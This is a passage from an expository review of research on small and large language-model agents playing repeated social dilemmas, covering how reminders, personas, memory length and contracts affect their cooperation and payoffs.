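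The programs come from an experiment with people by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. As with the extortionate partner that De Melo and colleagues used, steady cooperation earns a player the most in a long game, and this is true of all four programs. The programs' published probabilities give these expected totals for 30 rounds:

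| Partner | Always cooperating earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 55 | 32 | 30 |
| Mildly extortionate | 73 | 40 | 30 |
| Mildly generous | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Strongly generous | 90 | 90 | 69 |

Because the programs don't reason backward from the end, the known length matters only in round 30, when defecting adds at most 2 points. Tit-for-tat does badly against the extortioners because once both players defect in the same round, neither ever cooperates again.

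### Measuring reciprocity

Jung and colleagues used two measures, which they call regime discrimination and the conditional cooperation drop. Plainer names are the partner gap and the exploitation drop:

- The partner gap is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones.
- The exploitation drop is its cooperation rate after a round of mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the partner defected.

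Partner gap and exploitation drop measure reciprocity, not points earned. Tit-for-tat would have a partner gap of about 0.89 and an exploitation drop of 1. A player that earned the most points possible would score about 0 on both, because it would cooperate with everyone until the last round. A player that always defected would also have a partner gap of 0.

People don't play the highest-earning strategy either. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, participants cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs and 34.2% with extortionate ones. When a participant cooperated 10% less with the strongly extortionate program, the program lost 2.9 euro cents per round and the participant lost 1.1. Hilbe and colleagues think people accepted this loss to punish the program, probably out of a concern for fairness.

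A model whose only goal is its own total has no reason to give up points for fairness, but it isn't told its partner's rule, and an extortioner at first looks like a partner who always defects. A player who cooperates for the first three rounds has a 90% chance of seeing the strong extortioner cooperate by round four. If the partner defects every time, the player has lost only 3 points by testing.

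### Five small models

Jung and colleagues tested three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models, which are chat models without special training in long reasoning. All five have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Each model played 50 matches against each program.

| Model | Type | Partner gap | Exploitation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
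| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Llama cooperated slightly more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance" and treat it as a weakness. But cooperating with these extortioners earns more points than defecting. The reasoning models missed out on points because their matches against extortioners ended close to mutual defection, which earns about 30 points. Nothing in the results suggests that Llama's cooperation came from calculating these payoffs.

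Qwen's written reasoning shows the one-round calculation. In round 3 of one match, it let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. In round 14 of a match, it estimated p at one half from the record, compared 1.5 points for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and again chose to defect.

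The arithmetic is correct for a single round. The mistake is to treat p as fixed when it depends on what the model has just done. After mutual cooperation with the strongly generous program, p is 1. If the model then defects, p falls to 0.18 for the next round. The model therefore gains 2 points from a single defection but loses about 2.5 later, even if it goes straight back to cooperating.

### One added sentence

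Jung and colleagues added a reminder to the start of the prompt that a strategy earning the most right away "may not necessarily lead to the highest total score" by the end. They left the payoffs and rules unchanged and tested the reminder only on Qwen and Llama.

| Model | Partner gap | Exploitation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 → −0.10 | −0.28 → −0.18 |

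The round-by-round results show that Qwen's change came from its matches with generous partners. Its cooperation in those matches stayed high throughout with the reminder, but was lower and less stable without it. With extortionate partners, its cooperation collapsed quickly in both conditions. Llama's cooperation followed much the same course with and without the reminder.

A gap of 0.80 means Qwen cooperated in at least 80% of rounds with generous partners and at most 20% with extortionate ones. Its steadier cooperation with generous partners would have raised its score, but it still gave up points by defecting so often against extortioners. With the reminder, Qwen played much like tit-for-tat, and it did not learn during a match that an extortioner also rewards cooperation.

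The paper's summary table makes the effect look larger than it was. It compares Qwen's 0.80 with the reminder to 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models without it, although Qwen's own figure without it was 0.53. The abstract also reports the effect for "reasoning models", but only one of them received the reminder.

### Foresight or a hint

Qwen's improvement is good evidence that it could already sustain cooperation with a generous partner, because the reminder did not retrain the model or describe its partner, and the prompt already included the goal of maximising the total.

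This result is weaker evidence that Qwen began to think ahead. Defecting is the only move in the prisoner's dilemma that maximises the immediate payoff, so warning a model against maximising it is almost the same as recommending cooperation. Models can respond strongly to such cues. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents in a public goods game contributed about 65% of their money after reading sentences that alluded to unity and about 30% after reading sentences that alluded to proportionality.

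Qwen still stopped cooperating with extortioners after the reminder, so it was not simply obeying a hint to cooperate. But the prompt made the game easy to recognise by using the standard payoffs and the letters C and D, and the standard advice for this game is to cooperate first and then retaliate. The reminder may have led Qwen to recall that advice without calculating anything.

A control experiment could separate these explanations by using the same reminder in a game where defecting is best. For example, researchers could tell the model that its partner flips a coin in every round. Qwen's calculation from round 14 would then be right for the whole game, because defecting would earn an average of 90 points over 30 rounds and cooperating would earn 45. A model that looks ahead should ignore the reminder, while one that treats it as a hint to cooperate should cooperate more and lose an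 average of 1.5 points each time. The researchers have to tell the model about the coin, because otherwise a few rounds of cooperation would be a sensible way to test the partner.

Jung and colleagues did not run this control, although they had another suitable game. In a separate experiment, models played single rounds with strangers, where defecting always earns more. When the prompt said nothing about the stranger's reputation, the reasoning models still cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%. These figures are rough because the set included only ten such trials. But they fit poorly with the idea that reasoning models defect because they calculate the best move for one round, since that calculation would always lead them to defect here.

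Researchers running such a control also need to check that the prompt creates the incentives they intend. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point. That version judged cooperation against the prediction for a game with a known last round, but the prompt never told the models how long the game would last.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing test. It gave models identical records of past play and varied whether the instructions described a final round or possible future rounds. The models chose differently depending on which instructions they read. This shows that models can respond to a statement about the future, but the two instructions also describe different incentives, so a change in play may be correct. The coin-flip control would keep the wording of the reminder the same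 and change only whether cooperation pays.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment also shows that a long-run goal in the prompt does not guarantee cooperation. They asked models to maximise their long-run payoff in games with a 99% chance of another round after each one. In one game, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. With up to 40 past rounds in the prompt, the fully trained versions of seven small open models cooperated only about 10% of the time on average. Each model played with copies of itself, so defecting may have been each copy's best choice once the others had stopped cooperating.

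### Asking for patience

Stronger prompts instruct a model to care more about the future. *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) adapts its prompts from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how much people think about later outcomes. The long-term version describes the agent as, among other things, willing to sacrifice its immediate well-being for future outcomes, while the short-term version instructs it to let the future take care of itself.

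Two agents running on the same model, either Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B, harvested apples from two regions that each held up to five. At each step, the chance that an apple grew back in a region equalled the share of its apples still there, so an empty region stayed empty. All agents had the goal of earning as much as possible. With no instruction about the future, they stripped both regions early and earned little. The short-term prompt made them harvest even more greedily. With the long-term prompt, they waited or moved to the other region when apples ran low, which made the apples last longer and raised the pair's combined reward.

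Reminding agents that every round counts worked best when combined with practical advice. All the agents in the main comparison also had short instructions on avoiding invalid or uncoordinated actions and keeping track of the game. For the long-term agents, adding this advice raised the pair's reward by 31 points (at 5 points per apple) with Llama and 44 with Qwen. For agents told only to earn as much as possible, it raised the reward by 8 points with Llama and lowered it by 1 with Qwen.

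Nguyen and colleagues also tried the long-term prompt in fishing, pasture and pollution games similar to GovSim, with Llama 3 70B, which could calculate the sustainable catch but still emptied the lake in the first month. With the prompt, groups preserved the resource for longer and harvested more in all three games. Unlike the universalization sentence, the prompt didn't contain the safe amount, so it can't have helped by giving the model the answer to the arithmetic.

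Their results show less clearly whether patience benefits the individual agent. In groups of nine, the combined reward rose as more agents received the long-term prompt, but the paper does not report the patient agents' rewards separately. A patient agent among greedy ones may just leave them more apples. Agents can also become too patient. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more patient, the apples lasted longer, but the reward did not always rise, because agents sometimes left apples that they could safely have picked.

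### Giving the model a kinder character

Another approach is to give a model a persona, a short description of the character it should play. Phelps and Russell (2025), in work first posted in 2023 as *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 fifteen personas, three of each of five kinds. One altruistic persona was a "selfless philanthropist", and one selfish persona was a "cunning strategist". Each persona played six-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, against four partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one of which opened by defecting. The personas also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other cannot respond.

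| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation score in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 0.38 |
| Neutral | 56% | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 41% | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.03 |

A player who knew each partner's rule and wanted only money would always defect against the two unconditional partners. It would cooperate with the tit-for-tat partners for five rounds and defect in the sixth. Its average cooperation rate would be 42%, well below the rates of the altruistic and cooperative personas. On the newest version of GPT-3.5 in the experiment, the altruistic personas cooperated at least 75% of the time even with a partner who always defected, so they gave up at least $13.50 of the $18 they would have earned by always defecting.

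The dictator game largely serves as the missing control for the reminder, because giving never benefits the giver. The altruistic and cooperative personas gave more in it than the neutral ones, which suggests that these personas changed what the model was trying to achieve. The cooperative personas also responded to a partner's behavior, cooperating more when a tit-for-tat partner opened with cooperation. But they did not cooperate significantly more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection than with a partner that always defected, although only the tit-for-tat partner would have returned their cooperation.

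A persona can also affect agents that don't have it. Jung and colleagues ran groups of five copies of a model in ten-round matches and told two of the five to cooperate by default, punish defections briefly and never exploit the last rounds. Compared with groups without such members, the other three agents cooperated 14 percentage points more when the model was Qwen and 12 more when it was DeepSeek, but 12 points less when it was Llama and 9 less when it was Gemma. Exploiting such forgiving partners may have been profitable, but the paper reports these groups' cooperation rates, not their earnings.

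Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked models to write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing move by move. They found that the prompt's format changed how well aggressive strategies did relative to cooperative ones.

*CoopEval* objects that all such prompts work only if users or companies choose to apply them. The objection is stronger for altruistic personas, which can cost a user money, than for a reminder about the total score. A user whose agent is losing points by defecting against generous partners has a selfish reason to add the reminder, or to choose a model already trained to look ahead.

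## Five hundred rounds with a long memory

Agents in *The Memory Curse* were also told to maximise long-run payoff, but many still stopped cooperating once they could see a long record of past play. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds, but only 20.6% when it saw the last 80.

The researchers think that a record full of defections leads a model to repeat them and to reason less about the future. Their experiments support the claim about repetition better than the claim about reasoning.

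### Four games and a growing record

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. None is among today's leading models. Two or three copies of the same model played each other, and each copy wrote out its reasoning before it moved. In the prompt, the researchers told each copy that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the other players would see its move and might respond to it. They varied how many past rounds a copy could see, from 0 to 80, and ran each combination three times.

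According to the paper, each game actually had a 1% chance of ending after every round, up to a limit of 500 rounds. At that rate, fewer than one game in 100 would reach the limit. But the paper reports a total of 378,000 reasoning texts, which equals the number of rounds in 756 games of 500 rounds each, so the games seem to have run the full 500 rounds.

| Game | Each earns if all cooperate | Each earns if all defect | Most a lone defector can earn | Lowest δ for cooperation with grim trigger |
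|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Public goods game, three players | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.625 |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both players get the lower amount, and then the player who claimed more gives 2 points to the player who claimed less. Claiming 5 counts as cooperating. At a continuation probability of 0.99, cooperation is easily worth sustaining in all four games.

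Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of the largest declines and two exceptions.

| Model and game | No rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
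| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral's small decline in the trust game counts as one of the 18. In the ten combinations without a decline, agents cooperated at least 90% of the time whenever they could see two or more rounds. The researchers call these combinations "immune" to long memory, but most of the records contained hardly any defections, so they give little evidence of whether the models could forgive. Llama-3.3-70B was immune in three games, but its cooperation collapsed in the fourth.

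The low rates in the first column are less of a puzzle, since a partner who sees no history can't reciprocate.

Liu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on *The Memory Curse*, found smaller declines in games of 200 rounds. They compared seven small models at three stages of training. When they raised the number of visible rounds from 2 to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in models trained only to predict text, 8 points in models also trained on example answers, and 11 points in models trained further on preferences or rewards.

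Not every model follows this pattern. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), cooperation in a repeated dilemma declined over time in only three of twelve models. In the games run by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 cooperated more when it saw a long record of the game, while Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way regardless of how much of the record they saw.

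### Why this is a loss for the agents themselves

Gemma's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 points per round with two past rounds visible to 5.19 with 80 visible. Over 500 rounds, that is a loss of 1,700 points. The agents weren't told that the game would last that long, so the researchers also calculated the payoff with less weight on later rounds, in line with the stated 99% chance of continuing. By that measure, it fell from 8.79 to 6.32.

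This is a clearer case of acting against self-interest than most of the earlier ones. The prompt stated what the goal was, that many rounds lay ahead and that other players could respond. The partners here also reacted, unlike the scripted partner that GPT-4 refused to forgive. The same model earned more under the same rules when it saw fewer past rounds.

These payoffs show what the pair lost, though, not what one agent could have gained by changing its own play. Once both players are defecting, an agent that cooperates alone loses points in that round (100 in the prisoner's dilemma). But if the attempt restores cooperation for good, the agent gains 100 points in each of the 99 further rounds it can expect, so it should try whenever it thinks the chance of success is above about 1 in 100. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 114 points per round with 80 rounds visible, whereas steady cooperation would have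 earned it 200.

### How one defection fills the record

The decline can start with a single defection, perhaps caused by the randomness in how models choose their words. The partner retaliates, the first player defects again, and every defection goes into the record. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its prompt, so a record full of mutual defection makes another defection more likely.

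A short record makes it easier to recover from the retaliation, because two rounds of mutual cooperation replace a two-round record completely, while an 80-round record would still contain 78 older rounds. A short record doesn't end the retaliation by itself, since the last two rounds may both be defections.

Gemma's reasoning in the trust game fits this account. In round 3, with two rounds visible, one agent switched to cooperation to try to break a run of defections and get its partner to cooperate too. In round 256, with 80 rounds visible, an agent noted that its partner always defected and chose to keep defecting as well for a steady 4 points.

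In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B adopted a rule that made it almost impossible for cooperation to recover. With 20 rounds visible, one agent decided to contribute only after both others had contributed in the same round. If all three copies follow this rule, none of them will contribute first. With 80 rounds visible, the model's reasoning had shrunk by round 500 to restating the previous round's result before defecting again.

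The researchers compare this with how people behaved in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), where 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the same proportions. The students cooperated most, about 60% of the time, when they could see two earlier rounds with their current partner. They never saw more than four, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would play if they could see 80.

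### Counting words in the reasoning

To see how the models' reasoning changed with longer records, the researchers counted words that suggest distrust, such as "betray" and "risk", and words that suggest cooperation, such as "trust" and "mutual". The frequency of distrustful words hardly changed. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, it went from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand words as the visible record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, while the frequency of cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. The models seem to have discussed cooperation less without becoming more suspicious.

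A second count compared words about the future with words about past patterns and risk. With 80 rounds visible, words about the future made up 50.4% of the total in the immune combinations and 34.0% in the others.

These counts can't establish that a loss of foresight caused the defections. A model that has just seen 80 rounds of cooperation has an obvious reason to write about maintaining it, unlike one that has seen 80 defections. The word lists are also crude, since "optimal" counts as cooperative even if the model is calling defection optimal, and "consistently" counts as backward-looking even in a sentence about consistent cooperation.

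### Agents with unequal memory

The researchers next paired agents that saw 2 past rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agent always cooperated less than the short-memory agent. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, where the long-memory agent cooperated 4.2% of the time and the short-memory agent 32.3%. But the short-memory agent was always Player 1, and according to the paper the two roles have different payoffs, so part of the gap may come from the role.

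The public goods game treats all players alike, which makes it a better test. When one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. The rules turn these rates into average earnings per round:

| Group of three GPT-OSS-20B agents | Short-memory agent earns | Long-memory agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| All short memory | 1.24 | n/a |
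| One short, two long | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| All long memory | n/a | 1.11 |

The group does best if everyone has a short memory, but an agent does worst when it is the only one with a short memory. It earned less than the 1 point it could have secured by never contributing. The paper doesn't give separate rates for a group with two short-memory agents and one long-memory agent. If the long-memory agent contributed 5% of the time there too, it would earn about 1.37 points, more than in a group where everyone has a short memory. For this model, choosing how much an agent remembers would then itself be a social dilemma.

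Only some of the models fit the paper's description of distrust as contagious in these groups. Adding long-memory agents lowered cooperation for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral but made little difference for Gemma. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time in every group. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout contributed about 90% of the time, more than groups with only short-memory agents or only long-memory agents.

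### Replacing the past with invented cooperation

A long record could reduce cooperation simply because long prompts are harder to process. To test this, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column below comes from the main experiment, where agents saw only two rounds in total.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | 2 real rounds only |
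|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

In the strongest of the tests, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of moves with one 80-round record and 97.4% with another, so the record's length alone can't explain the collapse in cooperation.

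All five models also cooperated more when given 78 invented rounds than when given only two real rounds. So the invented record both removed old defections and gave the models a cooperative pattern to follow. A model that only copies the most common move in its prompt would behave the same way, so the result is not evidence that the models started to plan once the defections were gone.

In one variation of the traveler's dilemma, the invented history mixed rounds of full cooperation with rounds of the lowest claims. With only two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative history but 3.1% after a mixed one. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 99.0% to 94.5%.

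### Switching the reasoning off

The researchers then told the models to give only their move. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the trust game, compared with 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. The paper highlights differences like this one, but for each model the researchers chose the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most.

In the 28 combinations with 80 rounds visible, models cooperated more without reasoning in 17, less in 4 and equally in 7. Several of the differences were tiny. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 71.5 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds, both with and without reasoning. OpenAI designed the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so an instruction to skip the explanation may not have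 stopped them from reasoning.

High cooperation without reasoning may also just be a fixed response. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time even when it was given no history.

Reasoning has the opposite effect in some tasks that involve no other player. In one task, models looked up numbers and kept a running total, and they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this work and notes that this pattern disappeared when models reasoned before answering. A model that reasons can ignore an old arithmetic mistake because the mistake has no bearing on the right answer. But a partner's past defections are evidence of what the partner will do next, so reasoning about them may give a model good grounds for defecting.

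### Training a model to look ahead

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning to test whether such reasoning protects cooperation. They collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game, and another language model scored each text on how forward-looking and coherent it was and how specifically it used the record. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,751 training examples. They trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

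| Game | Before training, 2 rounds visible | Before training, 80 rounds | After training, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods | 74.9% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2% | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 37.8% | 34.8% | 100% |

With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not used in training. Two copies of the trained model would earn close to the full cooperative payoff in each game, which is a gain whatever its cause.

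The cause is uncertain. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral could have learned to think about the future or to end this kind of reasoning with a cooperative move.

The size of the gains fits the second possibility, that the training made Mistral more cooperative in general and did not simply undo the harm of a long record. In the trust game, a longer record had lowered Mistral's cooperation by only 3 points, but the training raised it by 65. With two rounds visible, training raised cooperation from 37.8% to 92.1%.

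The researchers argue that Mistral can't merely have memorised an answer, because the cooperative move has a different label in the traveler's dilemma. This is a fair point for that game, although 12% to 25% of its runs still collapsed into low claims at some record lengths. The other three games all label cooperation A0 in the prompts printed in the appendix. A model can also learn a general habit of cooperating without memorising any label.

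As with the reminder that Jung and colleagues tried, foresight can be distinguished from a habit of cooperating only in a situation where looking ahead is a reason to defect. Liu and colleagues created such a situation by telling models that the round was the last. In their public goods game, small models contributed 73.7% of the time in the final round and 73.2% when the game would probably continue, even though contributing in the final round can only lose the player points. Nobody has reported this test for the trained Mistral. If it learned foresight, it should defect when told that the round is the last and cooperate when told that more will follow, whereas a model with a habit of cooperating would cooperate in both cases.

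As a second control, researchers could train another copy of Mistral on reasoning that ends in cooperation but never mentions the future. If that copy improved as much, the forward-looking style would not explain the improvement. They could also include forward-looking examples from games that are about to end, so that some of the good reasoning leads to defection.

High cooperation among copies of a model does not necessarily show good strategy. Huynh and colleagues placed five commercial models with scripted partners. Some partners contributed so little that the group could never reach its target, and others contributed so much that the group would reach it whatever the model did. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did this consistently. When asked separately, several models could work out which choice paid more, yet their contributions hardly changed.

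### What agents should keep in their logs

The simplest remedy is to show an agent less of its past, and the main experiment supports this when every agent in the group has a short record. The best length varies, but most of the models that declined did best with one to five rounds visible. Gemma never contributed to the public goods when it could see only one round, but contributed 74% of the time when it could see two.

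Cutting the record also removes useful information. An agent that sees only two rounds can't recognise a partner that defects every tenth round, and the short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B lost points to partners with longer memories. A company that shortens only its own agent's log may therefore make the agent easier to exploit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a shorter window also stopped Gemma 3 12B from repeating its own errors on a long task, but only because the task didn't depend on anything from much earlier.

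A summary could keep the useful facts and leave out the long record of old defections. The researchers suggest this but didn't try it, and the evidence from other kinds of task is mixed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), models that kept rewriting their notes lost useful details and added false rules. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles perfectly without notes, but its accuracy on them fell when it used notes, even though the notes came from correct solutions.

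*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule can sustain itself. The agent acts on the rule, its actions enter the record, and it later infers the same rule from that record. Something similar could easily happen in a social dilemma. An agent with the note "this partner always defects" will defect, the partner will defect in response, and the new record will seem to confirm the note.

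Wang and colleagues had agents keep the raw record, write fresh guidance for each task, and discard that guidance afterward. This did better than storing summaries in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. In one combination, the success rate was 30.6%, compared with 18.9% for stored summaries. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent maintained the memory and decided when to remind the first, which worked better than keeping the memory constantly in view. The tasks in both papers involved no partner who could retaliate, so it is still unknown whether either method would help an agent restore cooperation.

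## Repeated play with changing partners

Agents that deal with each stranger only once have no shared history to learn from. *CoopEval* compares several ways of giving selfish players a reason to cooperate, including some that work between strangers. The models did best when they could sign contracts or hand their move to a mediator, and worst when partners changed every round and could judge each other only by past moves.

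The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. They prompted each model to maximise its own total points. The models played the four games from *The Memory Curse*, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Only the second player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The first has a reason to defect only if it expects the second to keep everything.

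### Five sets of rules

Each game came in five forms:

- In one-shot play, the players meet once and nothing is added to the game.
- With repetition, the same players continue with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, the continuation probability is the same, but each round brings new partners at random. In the simple version, players see their partners' own recent rounds. In the fuller version, they also see what those partners' earlier partners had done before, and so on.
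- With mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator, a published rule that acts for everyone who delegates to it.
- With contracts, players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves designed the mediators and contracts, which apply to a single round. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the program chose the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

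A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 points by delegating and only 1 by defecting instead. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating and defecting earn the same. Delegating therefore never lowers a player's score.

A good contract gives each cooperator 2 points from the other player's score. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each keeps 2 points. If only one cooperates, the defector's score falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. A player therefore earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does.

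The researchers proved that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach that outcome in an equilibrium of the game with the mechanism added. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough probability that play continues. As with the folk theorem, bad equilibria remain, because everyone can still defect and refuse to sign anything.

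For reputation, the full result holds only in the fuller version with an unlimited record. Players have to punish those who exploited others, but someone who sees only that a player defected can't tell whether that player was punishing or exploiting a partner. In the simple version, and in any version with a short record like the one in the experiment, cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but players might not want to carry out the threats that sustain it.

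### How much of the gain the models achieved

One-shot play serves as a control because a selfish player should defect in it. The newer models nearly always did, so when they cooperate under other rules, it is probably because of those rules and not a general habit of cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated in one-shot play about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time.

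The table shows how much of the possible gain the six models achieved on average, where 0% is what everyone earns if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
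| Reputation, fuller | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts and mediators reward cooperation in the current round, while repetition and reputation reward it only later. The averages are therefore what we would expect if models gave too little weight to later rounds, but also if they were unsure of their partners. Under the contract described above, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, whereas under repetition it is best only if the partner reciprocates. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests a third reason, that contracts state the new incentives openly while a record of past play needs interpreting.

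The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons. GPT-5.2 classified the justifications of every model except Gemini without reasoning, which gave no justifications. Under each mechanism, the most common justifications were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The models almost never mentioned beating the other player or making payoffs more equal. With repetition and reputation, they also wrote about trust and influencing what others would do.

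Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81% of the possible gain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had always defected when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. But Sonnet 4.5 could reason before answering, and its prompt included the probability of another round and a note that its moves might influence the other player's later decisions.

### Free-riding in the first round

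The clearest candidates for short-sighted defection come from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of both, even when they would keep the same partners.

In this public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 point, and the multiplier is 1.5. Each player earns 1.5 points a round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2. At δ = 0.8, a player with two grim-trigger partners can expect 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 points from always contributing and 2 + 0.8/0.2 = 6 from free-riding from the start.

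The models didn't know whether their partners were playing grim trigger. Contributing in the first round lowers a player's score for that round by half a point, whatever the others do. If both partners play grim trigger, the player gains a net 1.5 points by contributing, but if either of them always defects, the player loses the half point. A player who considers only these two strategies should therefore contribute in the first round if it thinks the chance that both partners play grim trigger is more than one in four.

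In the repeated public goods game, free-riding did not visibly lower scores in the mixed group of six models. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.16 points per round, the same as Gemini with reasoning. Free-riders did fall behind when their partners were more cooperative. Against the population left after a selection process described below, both Gemini versions and Claude earned about 1.49 or 1.50 points per round, compared with 1.31 for GPT-4o, 1.29 for GPT-5.2 and 1.24 for Qwen. These last three, the early free-riders, missed out on roughly 40% to 50% of what cooperation could add, although later defections may have contributed.

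The traveler's dilemma provides stronger evidence that defecting early was a mistake, because the models that did so earned less even in the mixed group. Gemini averaged about 3.5 points per round with and without reasoning, Claude 3.3, GPT-5.2 3.0, Qwen 2.7 and GPT-4o 2.4. Claiming the full 5 points every time against a grim-trigger partner would earn an expected 25 points, while undercutting at once would earn at most 14.

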